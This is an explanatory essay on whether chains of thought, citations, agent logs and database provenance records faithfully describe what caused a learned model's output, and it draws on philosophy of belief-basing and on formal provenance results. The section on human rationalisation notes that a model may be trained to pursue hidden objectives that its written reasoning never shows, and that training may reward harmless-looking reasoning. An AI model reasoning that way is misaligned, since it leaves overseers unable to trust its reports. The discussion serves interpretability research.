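# Whether derivation records faithfully explain the outputs of learned models

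## Derivation records and the two questions asked of them

A derivation record is a stored account of the steps or sources that supposedly led to a conclusion. AI systems now attach such records to much of what they produce. A chatbot lists web pages under its answer, a reasoning model prints paragraphs of working before its answer, and a software agent logs the files it opened and the commands it ran. A related term, provenance, means recorded information about the inputs, sources and processing steps behind a result. *PROV-Overview* (2013), a note from the web standards body W3C, presents provenance as a basis for judging whether data is reliable.

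People read derivation records to check a conclusion and to find out why the system produced it. A record can work well for checking and still mislead about the cause. This problem arises mainly with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training and not from rules a programmer wrote. The mechanism is the computation inside the component that produced the output, and nothing guarantees that the text stored beside the output describes it.

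### Who writes the record, and when

A proof is a list of statements in which each follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. A person or a program may write it, often long after someone first reached the conclusion. For OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (summer 2026), the company's model generated the mathematical arguments, and staff helped turn them into manuscripts and into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the release also included a model-written document that "reconstructs how the proof came together" from reasoning OpenAI had not published. A computer can verify the Lean files, but outside readers cannot compare the reconstruction with the reasoning text behind it.

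In a justification graph, the nodes are statements and the links show which statements support which. In the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s and 1980s, the reasoning program added each link as it made the inference. In newer designs, a language model supplies statements or links, either as it works or afterwards.

Database provenance links a line of output to the stored rows it came from. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) gives the example of a travel portal with one table of agencies and another of tours. A query for agencies with boat tours returns HarborCruz and its phone number, and the provenance of that line is two rows, the agency's own entry and its boat tour to Monterey. The database software can record this provenance while it runs the query, by carrying extra notes along with the data, or work it out later from the source data, the output and the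 query. Working it out later does little harm here, because the query is an explicit rule that anyone can run again.

A neural network has no such rule. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) contrasts a lineage query, which has a deterministic answer, with attribution, which infers what inputs mattered to a model. If a language model produces a number from what it learned in training, there may be no list of contributing records to recover, because the model never computed the number from records.

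A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model itself writes before its final answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so this text can influence the answer, though it may not do so in every case. In *Towards Computational Provenance*, Belay (2026) stresses that a chain of thought is generated text, not a direct observation of the computation, and that it may omit important influences or combine several operations into one.

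*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder et al., 2025) reports that, among methods that draw on outside sources, 58% retrieve the sources before the model writes and 18% search for them afterwards. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compared systems that write the answer and citations in one pass with systems that draft the answer first and add citations in a second pass. Human raters found every claim supported by its cited source in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, against 69% of those written in one pass. But a source retrieved only after drafting cannot have shaped the draft unless the model had already seen it in training, so citations added afterwards may be more useful for checking an answer but less reliable for tracing where it came from.

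An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by searching or running code, and its log collects the instructions, tool calls, tool outputs, memory entries and messages of a run. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts the links in such a log by origin. The software around the model records some links as events happen, such as a search returning a certain page. A human or a second model infers others after the run. The agent declares the rest, for example by citing a page, and Wang and colleagues consider these declared links the weakest. They also distinguish support from influence, because a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting anything.

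Finally, researchers draw attribution graphs from outside the model. Each graph shows estimated influences between a network's internal features for one prompt that the researchers chose. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build theirs using a more readable substitute for part of the network. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as a way to "(partially) reveal the steps a model took internally". An attribution graph is still an account that someone composed, but it is based on the network's activity rather than on text the network wrote.

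### Deriving a conclusion and explaining it

A reader can ask two questions about any of these records. The first is whether the conclusion can be derived this way. The reader can settle that by checking the logic, arithmetic and sources, regardless of who wrote the record. The second is a question about causes, namely whether the system reached the conclusion this way. Checking the steps does not answer it, because a correct derivation is correct no matter what produced the output.

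The two questions can have different answers, as an invented example shows. A bank uses a model trained on past lending decisions. The model refuses an applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 18,000, and the bank's file contains this record: debt divided by income is 0.45, the limit is 0.40, therefore refuse. The division is correct, and the refusal follows from the bank's policy. An auditor then resubmits the application with only the debt changed, to 10,000. The ratio drops to 0.25, well under the limit, but the model still refuses. When the auditor restores the debt and changes only the postcode, the model approves the loan.

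The test with the new postcode shows that a ratio above 0.40 was not enough for the model to refuse, because the ratio in that application was still 0.45 and the model did not refuse it. This rules out a defence that the test with the lower debt had left open to the bank, that the model had two separate grounds for refusal, each sufficient, and the ratio was one of them. The record is therefore unfaithful even though the derivation is valid, and it would probably still satisfy the applicant and the loan officer, who never see the altered applications.

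A further question is why training gave the model this disposition. Loan officers may once have routinely refused people from that district, or the postcode may stand in for something else in the old files. The auditor's tests establish that the postcode affects the finished model's decisions, but not how it came to do so. Deciding between these explanations would require studying the training data, and perhaps retraining the model on altered data.

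Present behaviour can be a poor guide to that history. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports 20 paired experiments in which two networks received different early training and then the same final training. Most pairs came to behave alike but still had measurable internal differences, which remained after a stress test of 50,000 further training updates on common data. Two lending models could likewise make the same decisions despite having different training histories.

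### Faithful, valid and plausible

A record is faithful if it correctly describes what the output causally depended on. A derivation is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, regardless of what caused the output. A record is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. A rationalisation is a record composed to support an output already settled on other grounds.

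*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for written reasoning. It calls a trace faithful if the trace reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, and valid if each step is correct by the rules of its field and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. Neither property implies the other. Suppose the lending model miscalculated the debt ratio as 0.54 and refused the loan because of it. A record containing that figure would be faithful but not valid.

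An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, or the reverse, and *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives an extreme example of each. A printout of all the numbers inside a model would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. An explanation copied from people's own account of which features matter when they make the same judgement would convince them entirely but have nothing to do with the model. Lyu and colleagues therefore endorse the rule that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human ratings of how good an explanation seems, because people who could tell by looking what the model had done would not need the explanation. They also acknowledge that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness and that researchers tend to define it through whichever test they run, so results from different studies are often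 not comparable.

The most detailed recent attempt at a definition comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. For them an explanation is faithful when it gives a correct simplified causal model of the computation behind the output. It need not mention every internal operation, only the causally important ones. They break this down into four requirements:

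- *Causal relevance.* The stated steps must make a difference. If one can replace a step with its negation and still get the same answer, the step was irrelevant.
- *Causal dependence.* The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning and not on something else. Their example is a model that finds the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It correctly derives a third side of 13 cm and a total of 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false hint that the three sides add up to 32 cm, the model may copy 32 into its last step and never mention the hint.
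- *Completeness.* The reasoning must disclose all the critical causes of the conclusion.
- *Soundness.* The reasoning should meet the standards of correct reasoning in its field, such as logic or law.

Soundness fits awkwardly in this list. Barez and colleagues write that it is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason incorrectly, yet they later call the four properties jointly necessary. It is more workable to read soundness as a standard for good reasoning. A model's real process may fail that standard, and a faithful record would then show the failure. On that reading, soundness belongs with validity, and the other three properties determine whether a record is faithful. The lending record passes only on soundness. Its ratio step made no difference in the auditor's tests, the refusal depended on something else, and the record omits the postcode.

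### Intervention and ablation

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of an input, a record or a network, with the rest held fixed, to see whether the output changes. An ablation is an intervention that removes or neutralises the part. For example, a person can find out which fuse feeds the kitchen light by pulling one fuse, leaving the others in place and checking the light. The auditor who altered a postcode intervened on an input. A researcher can also intervene on a sentence in a chain of thought, or on a group of numbers inside the network while it runs.

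If a record is right about what an output depended on, then changing that thing should change the output in a predictable way. Nwadike and colleagues propose this as the basic test of a reasoning trace. Observation alone would not be enough, because two things can occur together without either causing the other.

A null result takes more care to interpret, because changing a real cause can leave the output the same. Sometimes a backup takes over. If the kitchen has an emergency lamp that comes on when the power fails, pulling the right fuse still leaves the room lit. In a toy network built by Belay, a later step removes the effect instead. For the input 1, 1, 2, 1, the network adds the first three numbers and stores 4. It multiplies this by 5, adds the last number, and keeps the remainder after division by 16, which is 5. The answer is the remainder when that result is divided by 8, which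 is also 5. Belay then replaces the stored 4 with 12. The next internal value changes from 5 to 13, as the arithmetic predicts, but 13 divided by 8 also leaves 5, so the answer doesn't change. Someone who checked only the answer would wrongly conclude that the stored number played no part.

Positive results can also mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that deleting or rewording a step may produce text unlike anything the model would have written. If the answer then changes, the cause may be the unusual text rather than the loss of that step. Separating the two explanations remains an open problem.

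### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophical argument can establish whether having a good reason for a belief differs from holding the belief for that reason, and what more the second would require. It cannot show how often a particular model's records are wrong. Formal results can establish more within their assumptions, because a proof that two different processes can leave the same record holds for every system of that type. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the underlying point with sorting programs, two of which can return identical output for every possible list while using entirely different procedures.

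Case reports can prove that a failure occurs, and surveys can measure how heavily people rely on derivation records as explanations, but neither gives a failure rate for a particular model. Systems built around justification graphs, or around logical proofs that start from a neural network's perceptual outputs, can show how much of a derivation a machine can check or enforce once the learned component has produced its statements. Such checks do not explain why the component produced those statements.

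Controlled experiments directly test what caused an output. An experimenter can plant a hint in the input and check whether the written reasoning mentions it, or can edit the reasoning or remove a cited source and see whether the answer changes. These experiments can often show that a record is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. Barez and colleagues observe that a model that follows a planted hint without mentioning it has given an unfaithful account, but a model that does mention the hint may still have left out other causes or included steps that did not affect its answer.

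Measurements inside the network come closest to the mechanism, but they can also mislead, because a network can hold information that it never uses. Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models encoded the tense and grammatical number of words even though neither was relevant to the task. To show that an answer depended on information found inside a model, researchers have to alter or remove that information and see whether the answer changes.

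## Philosophical arguments about having a reason and believing for it

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, the epistemic basing relation is the link between a belief and the reasons for which a person holds it. Turri's *Believing For a Reason* introduces it with a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty. She disregards the evidence, tosses a coin, and believes he is guilty because it lands heads. She has a good reason for her belief but holds it for a bad one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* reports the general view that to be justified in holding a belief, a person must base it on a reason and not merely have one.

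If the juror listed the trial evidence as her grounds, the list would support her verdict well but misdescribe what led her to it. Theories of basing are attempts to explain what would make such a list correct. Philosophers developed them for people, but we can apply them to a model without assuming that it has beliefs. If we replace the belief with the model's output, each theory becomes a proposal about what a derivation record must describe correctly.

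### Causal theories and deviant chains

On a causal theory, a person believes for a reason only if the reason causes or sustains the belief. Turri starts from the idea that reasons make a difference. Suppose observers took an eyewitness's testimony to be a juror's reason for believing the defendant was guilty, then learned that it had no effect on whether she believed this or how strongly. They would conclude that the testimony had not been her reason. A causal theory explains why they would be right, because causes also make a difference to their effects.

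A derivation record meets this standard if the recorded premises produced the output. However, the cause of a belief can change over time. Most people cannot remember how they learned that tigers are native to Asia, so whatever first produced the belief may no longer sustain it. Similarly, if an agent stores a conclusion from one web page and later finds five others that agree, a log entry naming the first page gives the origin correctly but may be wrong about why the agent still holds the conclusion.

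Causing a belief is not enough to make something the reason for which a person holds it. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets flustered, drops a cup of tea and scalds a leg. The belief that Sylvia is there helps cause the belief that the leg hurts, but it is not evidence that the leg hurts. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

Derivation records face the same problem. Suppose a chatbot answers that a solvent boils at 78 °C and cites a page with that figure. When a tester deletes the page, the chatbot gives the same temperature in Fahrenheit, 172 °F. The page made a difference, but perhaps only by prompting the model to use Celsius, while the temperature came from training. A better test would be to keep the page but change its figure to 82. If the answer becomes 82 °C, the model depended on the page's figure.

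The philosopher Kevin McCain deals with deviant chains by counting only direct causes as bases. Roughly, a cause is direct if intervening on it would change the belief even with all other relevant events set aside. Seeing Sylvia is not a basis for the belief about the leg, because it affects that belief only through the spilled tea and the pain. A drawback is that basing does not pass along a chain of inference. If Sally infers *q* from *p*, and later infers *t* from *q*, then on McCain's account she does not base *t* on *p*, although he allows that *t* depends on *p*. In a ten-step derivation, only the inputs to the last step would be the basis of the answer. A faithful record would still have to describe the earlier steps correctly, because the answer depends on them too.

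Requiring direct causation does not exclude every deviant case either. Turri imagines a man, Wilt, whose belief that the lettuce has wilted directly causes his belief that the Patriots will win twelve games, because of a neural malfunction. Turri's solution requires the causing to manifest a cognitive trait, meaning a settled habit of forming or keeping beliefs, such as reasoning in a certain pattern. A single malfunction does not qualify. For models, this is a reason to repeat a test on many similar inputs, since one success might be a quirk of one prompt.

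Overdetermination is a problem for the idea of difference-making itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a table with four corner legs and a fifth in the centre, where either the four or the fifth alone would keep it upright. Similarly, a person may have two reasons that are each enough for her belief. It is natural to say that she believes for both, even though she would still believe if she lost either one. Turri admits that he has no clear intuitions about such cases. Neural networks can have comparable backup pathways. A record that lists only one of two sufficient grounds is accurate but incomplete, and a reader who used it to predict what would happen without that ground would be wrong.

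### Lehrer's lawyer and counterfactual theories

In 1971 the philosopher Keith Lehrer published a case meant to show that a reason need not cause a belief. A lawyer's client appears to have committed eight murders. The lawyer has absolute faith in fortune-telling cards, and he believes the client is innocent of the eighth murder because the cards indicate it. He then goes back over the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that does show the client is innocent of that murder, and he recognises that it does. But he still holds the belief only because of the cards, since he badly wants to think that one killer committed all eight murders and the reasoning alone could not overcome that wish.

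Lehrer holds that the lawyer still has knowledge through the reasoning. As quoted in the survey *Epistemic Reasons II*, he accepts that "the reasoning that gives him knowledge does not even potentially explain his belief". Many philosophers reject this view. Alvin Goldman found it wrong to credit the lawyer with knowledge if the cards alone fixed his belief. *Epistemic Reasons II* adds that the case works as a counterexample only if the evidence does not even partly sustain the belief, and that once readers see this, it is hardly clear that the lawyer knows anything.

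Lehrer and Goldman disagree about whether the lawyer knows that his client is innocent, but this matters less for derivation records than it seems. They agree about what caused the belief, because Lehrer stipulated that the reasoning did not cause it. Suppose the lawyer files a brief that sets out the reasoning and leaves out the cards. Even someone who sides with Lehrer about knowledge should therefore call the brief unfaithful.

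Marshall Swain tried to preserve Lehrer's verdict with a counterfactual theory, on which a reason also counts as a basis for a belief if it would have caused the belief had the actual cause been absent and the person still held the belief. If the lawyer had believed in his client's innocence without the cards, his wish for a single culprit could not have prevented him from believing it, so his reasoning would have produced the belief. Swain therefore counts the reasoning as a basis.

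Turri objects to Swain's theory with the example of a baseball game. Curt Schilling pitches brilliantly and the Red Sox win, while Pedro Martinez sits in the clubhouse. Martinez would have pitched and won if Schilling had not pitched, but Martinez still made no difference to this victory. Joseph Tolliver's counterexample shows that the theory can also reverse the direction of an inference. A physics student measures a pendulum's length and calculates its period from that, so she bases her belief about the period on her belief about the length. But if she had held both beliefs without the measurement, she would have inferred the length from the period. Swain's theory therefore wrongly counts her belief about the period as a basis for her belief about the length.

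A derivation record could pass Swain's test even though none of its steps helped produce the answer. For example, a model might copy an answer from a hint in the prompt and then print a correct solution. The record might pass if the printed steps would have produced the answer without the hint. Passing would then be useful evidence about what the model can do without a hint, but the record would not explain how the model arrived at this answer, as it was supposed to.

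### Endorsement

According to doxastic theories, a person bases a belief on a reason if she also believes that it is a good reason for holding that belief, whether or not it caused the belief. The lawyer easily meets this condition, because he recognises that the reasoning proves his client's innocence.

The difficulty is that people can approve of a reason without basing their belief on it. Turri describes Martin, who is exhausted after months of looking for an academic job. Martin judges that he has two good reasons to think there is life elsewhere in the universe: Mars has water below its surface, and the conditions for life are abundant throughout the universe. In his tired state, the point about Mars has no effect on him, and he believes only because of the second reason. This might be irrational, but it is surely possible, and a doxastic theory rules it out. In a stranger case from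 the Stanford Encyclopedia, a cult leader tells his follower Ezekiel that belief in God is a good reason for everything else Ezekiel believes. Ezekiel accepts this, yet he does not thereby come to base his beliefs about the weather on his belief in God. Young children pose the opposite problem, since they seem to believe things for reasons before they have any concept of evidence.

A doxastic theorist might accept a derivation record if its author sincerely endorsed it. A judge who signs an opinion that a clerk drafted could meet that condition, but the condition is much harder to apply to a language model. Asking the model whether the third step supports its answer produces another output with its own causes, and a "yes" may depend more on the wording of the question than on the step. An experimenter could rephrase the question many times to see whether the approval is stable. But Martin's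 approval of the evidence about Mars could also be stable and still have no effect on his belief.

Jonathan Schaffer's "debasing demon" extends this separation to all of a person's beliefs. The demon leaves her beliefs true and her reasons adequate, but makes her hold each belief for a reason that fails to justify it. She may also be wrong about which reason each belief rests on. She could sincerely write out a flawless derivation for everything she believes, and it would not reveal what the demon had done.

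Mixed theories again give causes a role. Robert Audi and Helen Longino require both that the reason cause the belief and that the person regard it as a good reason. Keith Allen Korcz accepts either condition, but adds that the endorsement must itself arise from the belief and the reason it concerns. That excludes Ezekiel, whose endorsement came from his leader. Critics find Korcz's either-or condition ad hoc. Ru Ye requires the reason to cause the belief, and to do so because the person believes that the reason supports it.

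Ye's condition would be demanding for a model, because researchers would have to show both that a recorded premise affected the answer and that it did so because the model represented it as supporting that answer. *Epistemic Reasons II* describes a weaker condition, under which a person must treat something as a reason but need not have the concept of a reason. This condition is easier to apply to models, because experimenters can observe how a model uses a premise across many questions without first settling whether it has beliefs about evidence.

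### What a pedigree is for

All these theories assume that a belief's origin or support matters, but some philosophers deny this, at least when the question is whether the belief is rational. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) describes two rival approaches to changing one's mind. On the foundations approach, an agent holds a belief only while it has at least one satisfactory reason for it. On the coherence approach, "pedigrees do not matter for rational beliefs". The agent keeps a belief as long as it fits with the others, and changes its beliefs as little as possible when new information arrives.

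Doyle's well-known truth maintenance system, built in 1979, stores reasons as links in a justification graph. Each reason lists statements that must be in the set of beliefs, statements that must be out of it, and the conclusion to draw if both conditions hold. When someone removes a reason, the program finds the beliefs that have lost their support and withdraws them. The program uses this record to determine which beliefs to keep, so the record has a causal role that most derivation records lack. To that extent, it correctly describes what keeps each belief in the set.

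Defenders of coherence raised several objections to storing reasons. Gilbert Harman and Peter Gärdenfors cited experiments in which people rarely remembered why they believed something and often kept the belief after its original evidence had been discredited. Doyle replied that a useful computer system need not imitate people. Gärdenfors also thought that keeping track of sources took far more effort than it was worth. Doyle answered with estimates of computing time. If no reason depends on the absence of a belief, an update takes time at most proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved. Allowing reasons that depend on an absence can make the time exponential, but Gärdenfors's preferred method can take exponential time too.

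That method ranks beliefs by how reluctant the agent is to give them up, and Gärdenfors hoped to recover reasons from the ranking. Suppose an agent believes that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If giving up the first belief means giving up the second, then the first counts as the agent's reason for the second. Doyle pointed out that this test fails when a belief has two independent reasons, because the agent can give up either one and keep the belief, so neither would count as a reason. This is the same problem as the five-legged table, and storing reasons explicitly avoids it.

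Doyle also separates the foundations requirement from the practice of recording reasons. Someone who thinks a belief's pedigree is irrelevant to rationality can still use recorded reasons to explain beliefs and to recompute them when something changes. Recomputing requires relatively little of a record. If a journal retracts a paper, for example, a list of every conclusion the paper supports is helpful however people first reached those conclusions.

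Explanation requires more, because the reader often wants to know what the system will do next. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by looking for snow. The label "wolf" may be correct for a given photograph, and a list of the animal's wolf-like features may support it well. Someone interested only in that photograph could ignore how the classifier reached the label, but someone about to show it a husky in the snow would need to know that it relied on the snow.

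### Whether models have reasons to give

Philosophers also disagree about whether an explanation of a learned model can give the *model's* reasons. *Epistemic Reasons II* illustrates the distinction with Jessie, who has groundless beliefs because of a brain lesion. The lesion is a reason why she has them, but not her reason for them. An explanation that gives someone's own reasons, the considerations in light of which they decided, is called a reason explanation. Snow is certainly a reason why the classifier answered "wolf", but philosophers dispute whether it could be the classifier's reason.

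Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends reason explanations with an argument from parity. When a city council bans tall buildings, people accept the explanation that it wanted to protect local parks and believed the ban was necessary to do so, without requiring scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that if this kind of explanation is good enough for assessing a human decision, it should be good enough for assessing the decision of a machine in the same role, unless some special feature of the machine justifies a different standard. He relies on Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, people can predict a chess program's moves fairly well without reading its code if they treat it as wanting to win and believing that certain moves are legal.

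Zerilli's standard requires an explanation to have roughly the form of beliefs and desires and to track what the system does, but it need not describe the internal states accurately. He imagines a parole tool that has learned a rule marking offenders over 21 as high risk if their offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale. Anyone who knew this and a couple of similar rules could predict that the tool would give a low-risk rating to a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence rated 7.

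The weak point in Zerilli's argument is the step from prediction to explanation. He accepts that an explanation must cite factors that actually operated, but he identifies these as the factors from which one could reliably predict the same result again. Factors that usually occur together can predict equally well even if only one of them affects the system. In one of his own examples, researchers could predict the scores of a real risk assessment tool from little more than age and previous convictions, although the tool explicitly used 137 variables. Their two-variable account might be a fair summary, but predicting the scores well does not rule out that another variable decided a particular prisoner's score.

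Schmidt, Baum and colleagues reach a similar position from moral responsibility in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that someone must often be directly responsible for a decision made with an AI system's help, and that this person cannot be responsible without an explanation of the system's recommendation. They think reason explanations suit this purpose especially well, and their main example is a disagreement between the person and the system. A doctor who disagrees with a recommendation can weigh a reason against her own, which she cannot do with a table of network weights. Her need for reasons does not settle whether the system has any that an explanation could report. Schmidt and colleagues take up that question in *The Reasons of AI Systems*. They start from the premise that people use these systems because they work so well, and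 argue that it can be fitting to explain outputs by a system's own practical reasons.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that explainable AI fails to provide reason explanations on either of the main accounts of them. The first account treats reasons as causes or dispositions. Graff finds it unclear how a black-box model's internal states could ground the attitude of taking something to count in favour of a decision. The second treats a reason explanation as an interpretation that shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's perspective. This requires that whoever gives the explanation can accurately answer why a consideration should count, and that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns. Graff thinks black-box models and the methods for explaining them meet neither condition. He prefers to treat the explanations as causal,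 and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to rely on them too much.

Language models complicate Graff's second argument because they readily answer questions about why a consideration should count. But Graff requires the answers to be accurate about the decision-maker, and fluent answers are not necessarily accurate. Even if Graff is right, a record can still be faithful. "The classifier answered 'wolf' because of the snow" correctly states a cause, whether or not snow was the classifier's reason.

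*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* also criticizes the parity argument, denying that human and AI decisions are equally opaque. Zerilli's council example offers one way to understand a regulative reason. After announcing that it banned tall buildings to protect the parks, the council may reject the next tower partly to stay consistent with its announcement. The stated reason then helps govern what the council does, even if it was not quite the original motive. A separate program that explains a classifier's output has no such effect on the classifier.

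### Idealised explanations

Even a purely causal explanation must leave things out, and Fleisher argues that it may also include falsehoods. He defends methods such as LIME, which explains a single classifier decision. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, such as a photograph with parts greyed out, and records how the classifier labels each one. It then fits a simple linear formula to those labels, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula indicates which features mattered.

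Critics call the result a rationalisation. Fleisher reconstructs their argument in three premises: the formula computes something different from the classifier, it does not always agree with the classifier, and an explanation with both defects probably provides no significant understanding. He accepts the first two but rejects the third, because successful scientific models have the same defects. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity and temperature by falsely assuming that its molecules do not interact. One model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both models still help people understand real gases and bats.

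Fleisher looks for three signs that a falsehood in a model is a useful idealisation rather than a plain error: it makes the model simple enough to grasp, it indicates which factors make no important difference, or it leaves out real influences so that one pattern is easier to see. He finds all three in LIME. He also concedes that different methods often identify different features as important to the same decision, so many current explanations may not be well supported.

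Barez and colleagues draw on Fleisher in allowing faithful explanations to simplify. But Fleisher's defence fits LIME better than most derivation records. LIME builds its formula from the classifier's responses to altered inputs, so the formula has at least been tested against the classifier's behaviour. A language model can write a chain of thought that nobody has tested this way. Physicists also know roughly when the gas law stops working, whereas the reader of a chain of thought usually does not know which parts are simplified.

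Fleisher also sets a limit, using the example of a refused loan. If the bank tells the applicant that her income was too low, but low income did not drive the decision, the bank has not given her the explanation it owes her, however simple and helpful the statement sounds.

### The comparison with human rationalisation

One might still think faithfulness is too strict a standard, because people do not meet it either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people often give plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own decisions. A shopper may list a product's merits when a subtle cue in the surroundings influenced the choice. Barez and colleagues also cite studies of split-brain patients, in whom the hemisphere that dominates language made up explanations for actions that the other hemisphere had started. If courts and employers still accept people's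 reasons, it may seem unfair to expect more of a chain of thought.

The comparison shows at most that people sometimes manage without faithful explanations, not that an unfaithful record is faithful. Barez and colleagues give three reasons to hold models to the higher standard anyway.

They first point out that when human decisions matter most, others can check the stated reasons against direct evidence such as official documents, while people often use a model's chain of thought without that check. This is a good argument for checking, but it depends on current practice. The difference would be smaller if, for example, a hospital routinely tested its model's explanations against altered patient records.

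Their second reason is that people are not normally trained to separate what they think from what they say, whereas developers can train a model, deliberately or by accident, to pursue hidden objectives that never appear in its written reasoning. The difference is one of degree, since lawyers and press officers do learn to offer reasons that will stand up to scrutiny. Still, the point undermines Zerilli's assumption that machine explanations are given in good faith. He assumed this because the classifiers he had in mind were too simple to have deceptive motives, but a language model's training may have rewarded it for reasoning that looks harmless.

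Finally, they argue that law and morality forbid arbitrarily inspecting people's thoughts, for example by brain scan or lie detector, but allow researchers to inspect the inside of a model. This makes faithful explanation a feasible technical goal for models in a way that it is not for people. Barez and colleagues acknowledge, however, that current tools for inspecting models often need a lot of computing power, do not scale to the most advanced systems, and can produce results that even experts struggle to interpret.

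## Formal results on what a provenance record determines

Database researchers can say exactly what a provenance record determines, because a query is an explicit rule and the stored rows are its only inputs. For example, a database might list three flights: *a* from Bergen to Trondheim, *b* from Trondheim to Oslo, and *c* from Bergen to Oslo. A query returns the cities a traveller can reach from Bergen with at most one change. Oslo is one of them, and the query can derive it either from *a* and *b* together or from *c* alone.

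### Why-provenance and how-provenance

The why-provenance of an answer is the collection of all sets of rows from which the query can derive it. For Oslo, these sets are {*a*, *b*} and {*c*}. How-provenance also records how the rows combine. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) represents it as a polynomial with one variable per row. Multiplication joins rows used together in a derivation, and addition separates alternative derivations, so Oslo's polynomial is *ab* + *c*.

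Replacing a row's letter with 0 shows the effect of deleting that row, without running the query again. If the airline cancels flight *a*, the polynomial becomes 0·*b* + *c* = *c*, so Oslo stays in the answer because *c* alone supports it. If the airline also cancels *c*, the polynomial becomes 0 and Oslo drops out. Green and colleagues proved that this method always works for queries that only select, combine and merge rows.

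The same polynomial can be used to answer other questions, such as how much the cheapest trip costs. If *a*, *b* and *c* are fares of 60, 80 and 190, "+" means "take the cheaper" and multiplication means "add the fares", then *ab* + *c* is 140. *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings* (2025) uses this interpretation to find the path with the lowest total weight between two points in a network.

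*Query By Provenance* (2016) describes why-provenance as the provenance polynomial without its exponents and coefficients. In an example from Green and colleagues, two output rows have the polynomials 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. The term 2*r*² stands for two derivations that each use row *r* twice. An older form of provenance pooled all the contributing rows into one set. That set is {*r*, *s*} for both outputs, although deleting *s* would remove only the second output. Why-provenance keeps separate sets, which distinguish the two outputs but do not give the number of derivations.

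Polynomials cannot express every dependence. Suppose a table holds two salaries, 10 and 20, in rows *x* and *y*, and a query asks for the highest. The answer should be 10 only when *x* is present and *y* is absent. Deleting a row can never change one of these polynomials from zero to nonzero, so no polynomial attached to the answer 10 is correct in every case. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011) proved this in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* and proposed storing the calculation itself, in effect "the larger of 10 if *x* is present and 20 if *y* is present". Doyle's truth maintenance system had handled dependence on an absence differently, by letting a reason list statements that must be "out", meaning not currently believed.

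Even when the polynomial is exact, nobody can work out from it how the software ran the query. Green and colleagues showed that it stays the same when a database joins its tables in a different order. This is convenient for checking an answer, since the support does not depend on the software's choices.

### One stored proof out of many

Many systems store a single derivation instead of the full polynomial. If the flight database had stored only *ab*, someone reading the record after *a* was cancelled would wrongly conclude that travellers could no longer reach Oslo.

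Soufflé, a program that runs the query language Datalog, has this limitation. Datalog rules can refer to their own results, and *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues, 2022) notes that Soufflé stores only the derivations with the fewest levels. In one of the paper's examples, a database contains the facts *C*, *D*, *E* and *F*, and the rules derive *A* from *B* and *C*, *B* from *D*, *C* from *E*, and *E* from *F*. The full polynomial for *A* is *CD* + *DE* + *DF*, but the derivation from *D* and *F* has an extra level, so a record of the shallowest derivations contains only *CD* + *DE*. If someone deletes *C* and *E*, this record evaluates to 0, although *D* and *F* still support *A*.

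Bourgaux and colleagues proved that the shorter record matches what a program would find if it applied all the rules in rounds and stopped as soon as it derived *A*. The shorter record therefore describes that run better than the full polynomial, but it is worse for predicting what would happen after a deletion, so a reader needs to know which of the two the system stored.

A stored proof can also contain detours. *The Complexity of Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (Calautti, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with five facts, in which point *a* is a source, *a* gives access to *b*, *c* and *d*, and *b* and *c* together give access back to *a*. The short proof that *d* is accessible uses only the facts that *a* is a source and that *a* gives access to *d*. A longer proof uses all five facts, going from *a* to *b* and *c*, back to *a*, and then to *d*. Because a proof can repeat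 this loop any number of times, *d* has infinitely many proofs, but only two sets of facts support it. Someone who saw only the long proof might think that access to *d* depended on *b* and *c*, but *d* would still be accessible if the links to them were deleted.

Calautti and colleagues therefore also consider a stricter kind of proof, which excludes the detour by requiring a fact that appears more than once to have the same derivation each time. But this does not make the computation easier in general. For some queries with recursive rules, deciding whether a given set of facts is one of the supporting sets is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

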